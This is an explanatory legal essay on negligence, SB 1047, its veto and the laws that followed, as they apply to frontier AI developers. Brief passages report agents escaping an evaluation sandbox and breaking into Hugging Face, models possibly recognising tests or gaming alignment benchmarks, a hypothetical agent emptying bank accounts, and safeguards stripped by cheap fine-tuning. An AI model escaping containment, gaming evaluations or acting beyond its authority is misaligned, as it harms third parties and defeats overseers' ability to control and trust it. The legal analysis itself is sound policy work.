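# Reasonable care and civil liability for frontier AI developers: SB 1047 and its alternatives

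## Liability, duties and who can sue

Civil liability is the obligation to answer in a civil court for a wrong, usually by paying money. In the United States it comes mostly from state law, and it already applies to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence. In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given those companies a special duty to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause, or help others cause, a catastrophe. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that breached it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and California and New York have since enacted laws of a different kind.

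Suppose a developer trains a powerful model and sells access to it over the internet. Someone with no connection to the company gets past its safeguards and uses the model to plan and write an attack on the control systems of an electricity utility. Power fails across a region for four days. A patient who depends on a ventilator at home dies, a cold-storage warehouse loses its stock, and restaurants that suffer no physical damage lose four days of trade. While the bill was before the legislature, ABC News's *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* gave the loss of the state's electric grid as an example of what the bill aimed to prevent. The attacker is the obvious wrongdoer, but may be abroad, anonymous or unable to pay, so the people who suffered losses will look to the developer for compensation.

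### The four elements of negligence

People who have suffered harm can sue those who wronged them under tort law, which is part of civil law. Judges made most of it while deciding cases, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Each US state has its own version, which its legislature can change by statute. The most general tort is negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, breaks a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and the plaintiff (the person suing) has to show that each is more likely true than not.

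*Duty.* A developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it, so it does not matter that the ventilator patient had never heard of the company. Defendants rarely contest this element, but the developer in the grid case would have some grounds to. Choi notes that people generally have no duty to stop third parties from doing harm, with exceptions such as when they had custody of the third party or actively increased the danger. The patient's family would argue that releasing the model increased the danger. Some courts might still find that the company owed no duty to victims so distant that nobody could have foreseen them at release.

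*Breach.* The developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would have taken. The test is objective, so a company cannot defend itself by saying that its engineers had not heard of a commonly used technique, or that the whole industry was just as lax. It does not have to adopt new research that practitioners have yet to establish. A jury normally decides whether the developer took reasonable care. In the grid case, the evidence would concern whether the company tested the model's ability to break into industrial systems, what it found, and how easily the stranger got past the safeguards.

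*Causation.* The plaintiff must first show that the blackout would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. The claim fails if the stranger could have done as well with a search engine, or if better safeguards would not have stopped the attack. The plaintiff must also show that the link between carelessness and injury is not too remote, which lawyers call proximate cause. The stranger's own crime makes this harder to show. Modern courts tend to hold that a third party's misuse breaks the link only where the defendant could not have foreseen it, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies will find it hard to call misuse unforeseeable when they have publicly warned about it. They also note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for misuse that everyone could foresee, partly because the judges thought such liability undesirable.

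A negligence claim requires damage. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. Bodily harm and property damage qualify, so the patient's family and the warehouse can sue. The restaurants probably cannot, because their loss is purely economic. Courts often dismiss such claims because the sums are hard to measure and the number of claimants has no obvious limit. A minority of courts allow them where they can confine them to an identifiable class.

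Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a case similar to the grid case, in which a company releases a system without carefully checking its potential for misuse and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law, but acknowledge that there is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models and that the states may well diverge, as they have over guns. A lawyer advising the warehouse in the grid case could therefore make only an informed guess about whether its whole claim would succeed.

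### Duties from judges and duties from legislatures

California's general duty of care is part of the common law, the rules that judges developed, but it is also written into statute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, cites section 1714(a) of the Civil Code as existing law, under which people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The same sentence covers drivers, landlords, surgeons and software companies, and courts have had to work out case by case what it requires.

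A legislature can write a more specific duty that settles in advance which companies owe it, what steps they must take and by when. Under the common law, a developer learns what reasonable care required only when a court rules on a past failure, often years later, and such rulings are few because parties settle most viable claims. But a court can judge each case on its facts, using the field's latest knowledge, while a detailed statute may go out of date. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider that adaptability one of the main reasons to keep tort law even where good regulation exists.

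A statutory duty can also apply before anyone is hurt, as a speed limit does. SB 1047 took the standard of reasonable care from the common law but, like such statutes, applied it before any harm occurred. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text that went to the governor, refers to a developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model" that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A covered model was one above set thresholds of training computation and cost. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain acts, or something comparably grave. Because the duty concerned the risk a model poses, the grid developer could have been in breach before any blackout, whereas in negligence nobody has a claim until the blackout does damage.

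The two kinds of duty affect each other in court. If a defendant has broken a statute meant to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred, judges often treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive proof, which lawyers call negligence per se. Complying with a statute helps a defendant, but courts do not usually treat it as a complete defense unless the legislature has told them to. SB 1047 would have kept these rules, because its duties were to apply in addition to those under other law. The patient's family could still have sued in negligence and cited a violation of the bill as evidence.

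### Compensation, civil penalties and injunctions

A court that finds against the developer can order several things, and they serve different people.

Compensation, or compensatory damages, goes to the victim and equals the victim's loss. The warehouse recovers the value of its stock. In bad cases a court may add punitive damages beyond the loss, to punish and deter.

A civil penalty is money paid to the state for breaking a law, and the statute sets the amount. California's *Health and Safety Code section 1385.0033*, as published by Public.Law, is typical. A violator owes between $1,000 and $7,500 for each violation, and the attorney general sues for the money in the name of the people of California. The amount does not depend on how much anyone lost. SB 1047 would have tied its main penalty to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and the money would have gone to a state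 law-enforcement fund rather than to the warehouse.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, for example to withdraw the model until its safeguards work. Courts grant injunctions sparingly. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, says that existing California law allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. In the grid case, an early injunction might have kept the power on. Damages and penalties could have done so only if fear of paying them had made the developer take more care.

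### The attorney general

Every US state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer. (The United States Attorney General, who runs the federal Department of Justice, is a separate official.) According to the National Association of Attorneys General, voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California. The governor appoints the attorney general in five states, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the state supreme court does so in Tennessee. Article V, section 13 of the *California Constitution*, as published by Justia, makes the attorney general responsible for seeing that the state's laws "are uniformly and adequately enforced" and gives the office supervision over every district attorney and sheriff.

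The California Attorney General's office represents the state and its people as a whole. Its *General Contact Form* warns that the office cannot represent individuals or give them legal advice. The office will tell the warehouse owner who calls after the blackout to contact a private lawyer. Statutes such as the health code provision supply many of the attorney general's powers to sue, but according to a Public Affairs Council presentation, most attorneys general also have common-law powers to protect the public interest without specific statutory authority.

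The warehouse and the attorney general can both sue over the same blackout. The warehouse sues over its own loss, keeps what it wins, and can proceed whether or not any official supports the case. The attorney general can sue when losses are spread across many people, as when a million households each lose the food in their refrigerators and hardly any would find a lawsuit worth the trouble. But the attorney general can also decline to sue, for lack of staff or evidence or for political reasons, and if a statute gives its remedies to that office alone, nobody else can claim them.

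A prosecution charges someone with a crime, which the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison. In California, district attorneys bring most prosecutions, though the state constitution directs the attorney general to prosecute where a county is not adequately enforcing the law. The stranger who attacked the grid would face prosecution if caught, but a developer that had only violated SB 1047 would not, because the final bill created no new crimes. The attorney general's case against the developer would have been civil.

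### Three questions to put to any regime

Negligence, SB 1047 and the alternatives to both can be compared by what conduct breaks the rule, who may sue, and whether anyone must be hurt before a suit.

If the utility's engineers had instead spotted the intruder and locked the system with minutes to spare, the developer would have been just as careless. But carelessness breaks the rule in negligence only when it injures someone, and the injured person is the one who sues, so almost nobody would have a claim. Under the health code provision, the attorney general can sue over the violation even if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 fell between the two. Failing to take reasonable care would have been a breach, and the attorney general would have brought the case, but the bill reserved its main penalty for violations that caused harm or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Whether an attack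 that failed by minutes meets that description is open to argument.

The alternatives change one or more of these answers. Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm however careful it was, but it still requires an injury. Under a disclosure law, the breach is a failure to publish or report, and a state can penalise it even when no harm has occurred.

### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

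State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed liability for foreseeable safety risks in September 2023 in a framework bill, SB 294. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, already referred to "reasonable care" and to the attorney general holding developers to account for severe harm or an imminent threat. The early text was more demanding than that suggests. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 2 April required a developer to determine before training whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, and to certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude it would have had to adopt a set of safeguards. A new state body, the Frontier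 Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates.

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The version analysed on 18 June in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) required a developer's written plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill.

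Wiener announced the decisive amendments on 15 August. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the most common standard in existing tort liability, and removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. They also changed which remedies required harm or imminent risk. In the spring versions, as the two committees summarised them, injunctions and damages required it but civil penalties did not. In the final text, the main civil penalties required it, and injunctions followed the ordinary rules.

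The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it 30–9 the next day. It reached the governor on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was deployed in a risky setting. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message contains no argument against reasonable care as a standard or against giving the attorney general the power to sue.

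Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for a second bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

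## What SB 1047 required of developers

SB 1047 was vetoed, so none of its duties took effect. Under the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses of the California Legislature passed, the duties would have fallen mainly on companies that trained "covered models", and nearly all of them concerned "critical harm". The law's reach therefore depended on how the bill defined those two terms.

### Covered models

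Until 2027, a covered model was one trained using more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that computer chips perform), where that computing cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average market prices for cloud computing when training began.

Earlier versions of the bill counted only operations. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the cost condition was added because computing keeps getting cheaper, and a fixed number of operations would eventually have covered small companies. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, a model reaches both thresholds at the same time. If the price falls to fifty cents, a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, so cost alone decides whether the bill applies.

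Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

California's Government Operations Agency was to revise both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

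### Critical harm

The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where its conduct kills, seriously injures, or damages or takes property, and would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
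- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The attack on the electricity utility falls under the second heading if the model's instructions were precise enough and the losses large enough. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or specify whether "damage" includes purely economic losses, such as the restaurants' lost trade. Including those losses could decide whether a four-day blackout reaches $500 million.

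An AI agent that emptied bank accounts on its own initiative would have come under the third heading. Theft requires a particular state of mind, so a court would have had to decide what state of mind to assume in a hypothetical human who did the same thing.

Three exclusions narrowed the list of harms. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found without a covered model. It also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to do the harm. Finally, it excluded harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

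### Duties before training

The first duties applied before training began. The developer needed reasonable cybersecurity to stop outsiders from accessing the model, misusing it or modifying it unsafely, and the protection had to account for highly skilled and well-funded attackers. The main thing to protect was the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

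The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant promptly stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. In doing so, it had to consider whether the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, for example if a utility was running its systems on the model.

Most of the detail concerned the safety and security protocol. This document had to specify protections that would, if the company implemented them successfully, satisfy its duty of reasonable care. It also had to:

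- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them;
- lay down a testing procedure for the model and its modified versions;
- explain how the tests dealt with changes that others might make later, and with the possibility that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one;
- describe when the company would shut the model down, and how the protocol itself could change.

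Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying out the protocol. The company had to review it every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the attorney general the full version on request. The company could redact only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information.

SB 1047 did not specify which tests developers had to run or how strong their security had to be. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, presents this as an advantage because developers could choose their own methods. But a company could also write itself an easy protocol and follow it. A final pre-training duty addressed this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks. A developer that fully complied with a weak protocol could therefore still be in breach of this duty.

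The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, read it clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047* and considered transparency its main addition to existing law. Outsiders would have known that a covered model was in training, and could have read and criticised the plan for it while there was still time to change the plan.

### Duties before use or release

The next duties began when the developer first used the model for anything other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. Both public release and ordinary work inside the company triggered them. A developer whose engineers used a finished model to write software would have had to meet these duties even if no customer ever saw the model.

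The developer first had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and keep the records until five years after the model went out of use. In the grid case, investigators could have learned from those records how well the model could break into industrial control systems and what the company knew when it released the model.

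The developer then also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to the model.

The bill also prohibited a developer from using or releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Suppose the grid developer has installed every safeguard known to the field, but its testers still bypass them in an afternoon and obtain working attacks on utilities. The developer can do nothing more to the model itself, but it can still withhold the model from the market. If a reasonable developer would withhold it, releasing it would violate the bill.

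The prohibition had the same exception for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Without it, a developer would have had to run the model to find out whether it was allowed to run it. The exception let a company keep a very dangerous model and study it internally, subject to the security and other duties that began before training.

Evaluation can itself cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If SB 1047 had been in force and the models had been large enough, OpenAI could have relied on the exception only if the evaluation was reasonable, and a court would probably have considered how well the company had isolated the agents.

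### Audits, statements and incident reports

From 2026, each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, and it had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's first use or release. Each statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them even if followed.

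Safety incidents had to reach the attorney general within 72 hours of the developer learning of them, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. The bill counted four kinds of event:

- a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested;
- theft, leak, escape or malicious use of the weights;
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable critical harm.

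Each counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. No one had to have suffered any loss.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the first description, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho's outlet that settling for that narrower law had been a mistake.

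SB 1047 also prohibited developers from stopping employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliating against them for doing so. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints. Companies renting out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to shut down what those customers were running. The developers' duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract.

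### An open-weight model fine-tuned by a stranger

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Suppose the grid developer had done this, and the stranger had cheaply fine-tuned the model to stop refusing to help with attacks. Brookings reported in 2024 that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

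A stranger who fine-tuned a copy of a covered model for far less than $10 million was not a developer and had no duties under the bill. thezvi concluded that responsibility for such a copy stayed with the original developer. That was probably the intention, but the bill's wording does not support it well. The bill extended many duties to "covered model derivatives", and a fine-tuned copy counted as one if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes almost every fine-tuned copy that strangers make.

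A court might have corrected the error, since the bill called for a liberal reading in line with its purposes, but it might not have needed to. The original model was itself a covered model, and the developer's duty extended to the risk that the model would materially enable someone else to cause a critical harm. The protocol also had to explain how testing addressed later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. A developer that tested its model only with its safeguards in place would have had trouble showing that it had complied.

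Supporters of open models objected most loudly to the shutdown requirement. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that a "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control a model after releasing it. The objection had some basis in the June version of the bill. According to Brookings, that version limited the requirement to derivatives under the developer's control, but set no such limit for "a covered model" itself. The August amendments extended the limit to covered models, so developers had no duty to shut down copies on other people's machines. thezvi considered this a potentially dangerous concession to open models, because nobody would be able to shut those copies down in an emergency.

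The amendments left a second difficulty for developers that publish their models' weights. These developers can do very little after release, whereas a company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. Almost all of an open-weight developer's reasonable care therefore has to come before release. Brookings accepted that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerously capable model without restriction. For such a model, the bill could have amounted to a ban on open release.

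Brookings replied that this matters only to the extent that negligence law does not already require the same care. But under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued over the decision to publish without waiting for an injury.

Even so, a developer's burden would have depended on what its model could do. The developer of an open-weight model with no dangerous capabilities would have had the same paperwork as the developer of a closed one, and the bill would not have barred the model's release.

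### A small biology model

Suppose a startup spent $2 million training a model on genetic sequences, and the model was better at designing dangerous pathogens than any general-purpose chatbot. The startup would have had no duties under SB 1047, including any duty to write a protocol, test the model or report an incident. The bill listed biological weapons first among critical harms, but it counted a harm only if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or materially enabled it.

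The Government Operations Agency could not have closed this gap, because a $2 million model would have stayed below the $100 million floor however far the agency lowered the operation count. The bill would have applied only if a covered model were also involved, for example if someone without training in biology used a large general-purpose model to operate the specialised one. Even then, the large model would have had to contribute materially to the result.

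SB 1047 deliberately focused on the best-resourced developers. Brookings describes this focus as a key feature of the bill, which spared startups and academics the cost of audits and compliance statements. A startup outside the bill's scope had only its ordinary duty under negligence law.

### Capable models below 10^26 operations

The biology model escapes because it is specialised. By late 2026 it was clear that general-purpose models near the frontier could escape too. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published data on the company's Claude models in December. In Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,

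 the training total for most Claude models released in 2026 is below 10^26 operations, and that includes some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the statement that many "used considerably less" and adds that the totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as intended. A commenter on the same page, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to be above the line, and guessed that they are.

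When the bill passed, thezvi thought every existing model fell below the threshold. Two years later, most new Claude models were still below it, although they were far more capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the gains to better algorithms and reinforcement learning. A count of operations measures how much computing went into a model, and developers have learned to get more capability from each operation.

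Under the enrolled text, Anthropic would have had no duties for those models in 2026. From 2027 the agency could have lowered the operations threshold, but the $100 million cost floor would have remained. In 2024, thezvi was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. If so, lowering the threshold would have covered no more models, and only the legislature could have lowered the cost floor.

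The gap would also have weakened the law for models above the threshold. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained it from a source other than a covered model. A model below the threshold was such a source, so if it would answer a dangerous question for any member of the public, the developer of a model above it could have argued that its own model's answer to the same question fell within the exclusion.

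In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed lower threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported him as saying that it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers to the advantage of rich ones.

Measuring capability directly would fit the purpose better, but SB 1047's first duties applied before training, when a developer can estimate operations and cost but has no model to measure. Kaplan discusses one possible substitute, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength, but it does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were considering it for voluntary limits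 on the pace of development. The omission of reinforcement learning would be a problem for those limits and for any law that used the measure.

### Newsom's objection and the replies

Newsom said the central question in the debate was whether the law should set its threshold by the cost and computation behind a model or by the system's actual risks. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and pointed to work under way at the federal AI Safety Institute and in state agencies assessing threats to infrastructure.

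Wiener's public reply was mainly about the consequences of having no law. In a statement to which Legal Dive referred, he said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that Congress was unable to act. This is a better reply to a call for delay than to a complaint about the choice of threshold.

Supporters defend the threshold itself by arguing that restrictions on use come too late. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi argued that once a dangerous system exists, the state has no way to enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system does. The grid case supports this argument. The stranger bought ordinary access to a general-purpose product and used it against a utility, so a regulator could not have noticed beforehand that he was deploying the model in a high-risk environment. A rule for AI in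 power stations would have applied to the utility, which had done nothing wrong.

Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" is also weaker than it sounds, because the duties applied once per model, however many uses it had, and the safeguards had to address only critical harm. A business using a covered model to summarise its email would have had no duties under the bill.

He was right that dangerous models could fall below the bill's threshold, and Anthropic's figures now support that point more strongly than the evidence he had in 2024. But the figures are an argument only against this threshold, and regulating by use would not have covered those models' worst misuses either. A legislature could keep SB 1047's duties and use a better test for which developers owe them.

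## What reasonable care means when the harm is catastrophic

SB 1047's main duties depended on the phrases "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk". The bill defined neither, so courts would have had to take their meaning from negligence law. Judges developed that law through cases about road accidents, surgery and shipping, where losses are limited. Those losses also happen often enough for people to learn roughly how likely they are, but nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes.

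### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a lawsuit over a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes that held a row of six barges to a New York pier. The row soon broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in a barge called the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

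In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit agreed. He reviewed a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He explained that there could not be one, because the care an owner owes depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the loss if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

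Hand put no figures into his formula. He thought it fair to expect a bargee on board during working hours because the harbour was crowded, January days were short, and in the haste of wartime somebody was likely to handle a barge carelessly. The owner lost a third of its compensation for the sinking.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is between a precaution's cost and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on better safeguards before releasing a model. Without them, the model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $500 billion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $50 million. The safeguards would halve that chance, and so prevent $25 million of expected loss. Since that is more than they cost, a developer that leaves them out is negligent.

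If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the same safeguards cut the expected loss from $5 million to $2.5 million, and a developer that declines to spend $20 million on them has still taken reasonable care.

| Chance of catastrophe without the safeguards | Expected loss | Expected saving | Cost of safeguards | Is leaving them out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $25 million | $20 million | Yes |
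| 1 in 12,500 | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | Break-even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $20 million | No |

Suppose one expert witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 15,000. They would agree on nearly everything about the model but disagree about whether the developer was negligent.

### A probability nobody can measure

People who worked in New York harbour had some idea how often barges broke loose, because they had seen it happen. No model has caused a $500 billion loss, so an expert has to estimate the chance of one from indirect evidence, such as tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but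 outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even over a period of months.

Expert estimates of AI risk are of limited help to a court because they don't cover the chance that one release will cause a catastrophe. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that a senior researcher gave that estimate in September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, and describes the figure as his personal estimate for the next decade. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its own models' misalignment as "low". The two statements are compatible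 because Hubinger was talking about ten years of AI from every company, and Anthropic about the models it had in July. If one release accounts for a thousandth of a 10% risk, its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and reasonable care requires the $20 million precaution. If it accounts for a ten-thousandth, the chance is 1 in 100,000 and, for a $500 billion loss, reasonable care does not require the precaution.

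Extinction makes the loss (L) as hard to work with as the probability (P). There is no agreed dollar value for extinction, and if the value is large enough, the test requires almost any precaution, however small the probability.

Still, a court can use the formula to decide many questions without an accurate probability. A precaution that costs $100,000 and halves the risk of a $500 billion loss is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1 in 2.5 million. Few experts would testify to a lower chance for a model that could attack power grids. By contrast, a delay that costs $1 billion in lost business and removes the risk entirely is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 in 500. A court could therefore fault a developer with some confidence for skipping a cheap test, but it would be close to guessing when it decided whether the developer should have held back the model.

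Juries rarely hear the formula. California's standard instruction asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. The plaintiff has the burden of proof, so if neither side can offer a credible probability of the harm, the plaintiff would struggle to show that reasonable care required an expensive precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm regardless of how likely it had been.

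### Custom and expert knowledge

A court that cannot calculate which precautions were worth taking can look at what other companies did. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. However, following them does not prove that a developer was careful.

Hand rejected that idea fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater, but a gale came up the next day and the last barge in each tow sank (*The T. J. Hooper*, Hand, 1932). Other tugs on the same route had learned of the official forecast and taken shelter. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the broadcasts because their only radio sets belonged to crew members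 and were out of order.

Hand held the two tugs liable even though only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios. In a passage that Whitney's *Case brief* reproduces for economics students, he accepted that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but thought that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required". A good radio was cheap and reliable and gave the barges great protection.

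The decision is narrower than that sentence. Hand found no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he never had to condemn a practice that everyone followed. Judges have remained cautious about condemning such practices. A federal appeals court later cited his opinion but declined to fault Great Lakes cargo ships for lacking watertight compartments, because the trade had carried cargo that way for decades and the case concerned only property. The court added that passenger ships might well be different. If courts demand more when lives are at stake, a developer whose model could kill thousands should not expect much deference to its industry's customs.

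The radio case poses the greatest legal risk to an AI developer that omits a safeguard one of its rivals already uses. If a rival limits what its models will explain about industrial control systems, at modest cost, the grid developer will have trouble justifying not doing the same. If every company omits the safeguard, a plaintiff can rely only on Hand's general remarks. That may well be the usual situation. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too costly.

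Custom does settle whether a doctor or lawyer was negligent. A doctor who follows an established school of practice is not negligent, even if most doctors belong to another school and think the treatment wrong. Choi suggests that this "customary care" may suit AI development better than reasonable care, because practices are changing fast and experts disagree. It would at least force AI experts to explain in court what the custom is, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But medicine had long training, licensing and a large profession before judges deferred to it. A handful of competing companies is a poor source of custom, and if Benton is right, courts that deferred to them would adopt the standard of an industry that spends too little on safety.

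A developer's expertise and its knowledge of its own model both raise the standard of care it must meet. Choi thinks courts might expect someone who builds AI models to know what a person with a doctorate in machine learning would know, while holding someone who cleans training data to a lower standard. American courts also consider what a defendant knew beyond what its peers did. If the grid developer's own testers had found a way past its safeguards, a court would ask what a reasonable company would do with that result, even if the developer's rivals were unaware of the problem.

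### What a developer's own documents would prove

Frontier developers publish a good deal of what a plaintiff would want to show they knew. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misalignment is low, partly because its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the company could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", and that the company disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not previously noticed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the higher rating to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

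Such a document is good evidence that a harm was foreseeable but poor evidence of its probability, P, because "low" can describe both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Reasonable care requires the $20 million precaution only at the higher of those probabilities. The document also helps the company by showing that it looked for risks and took some of its findings seriously.

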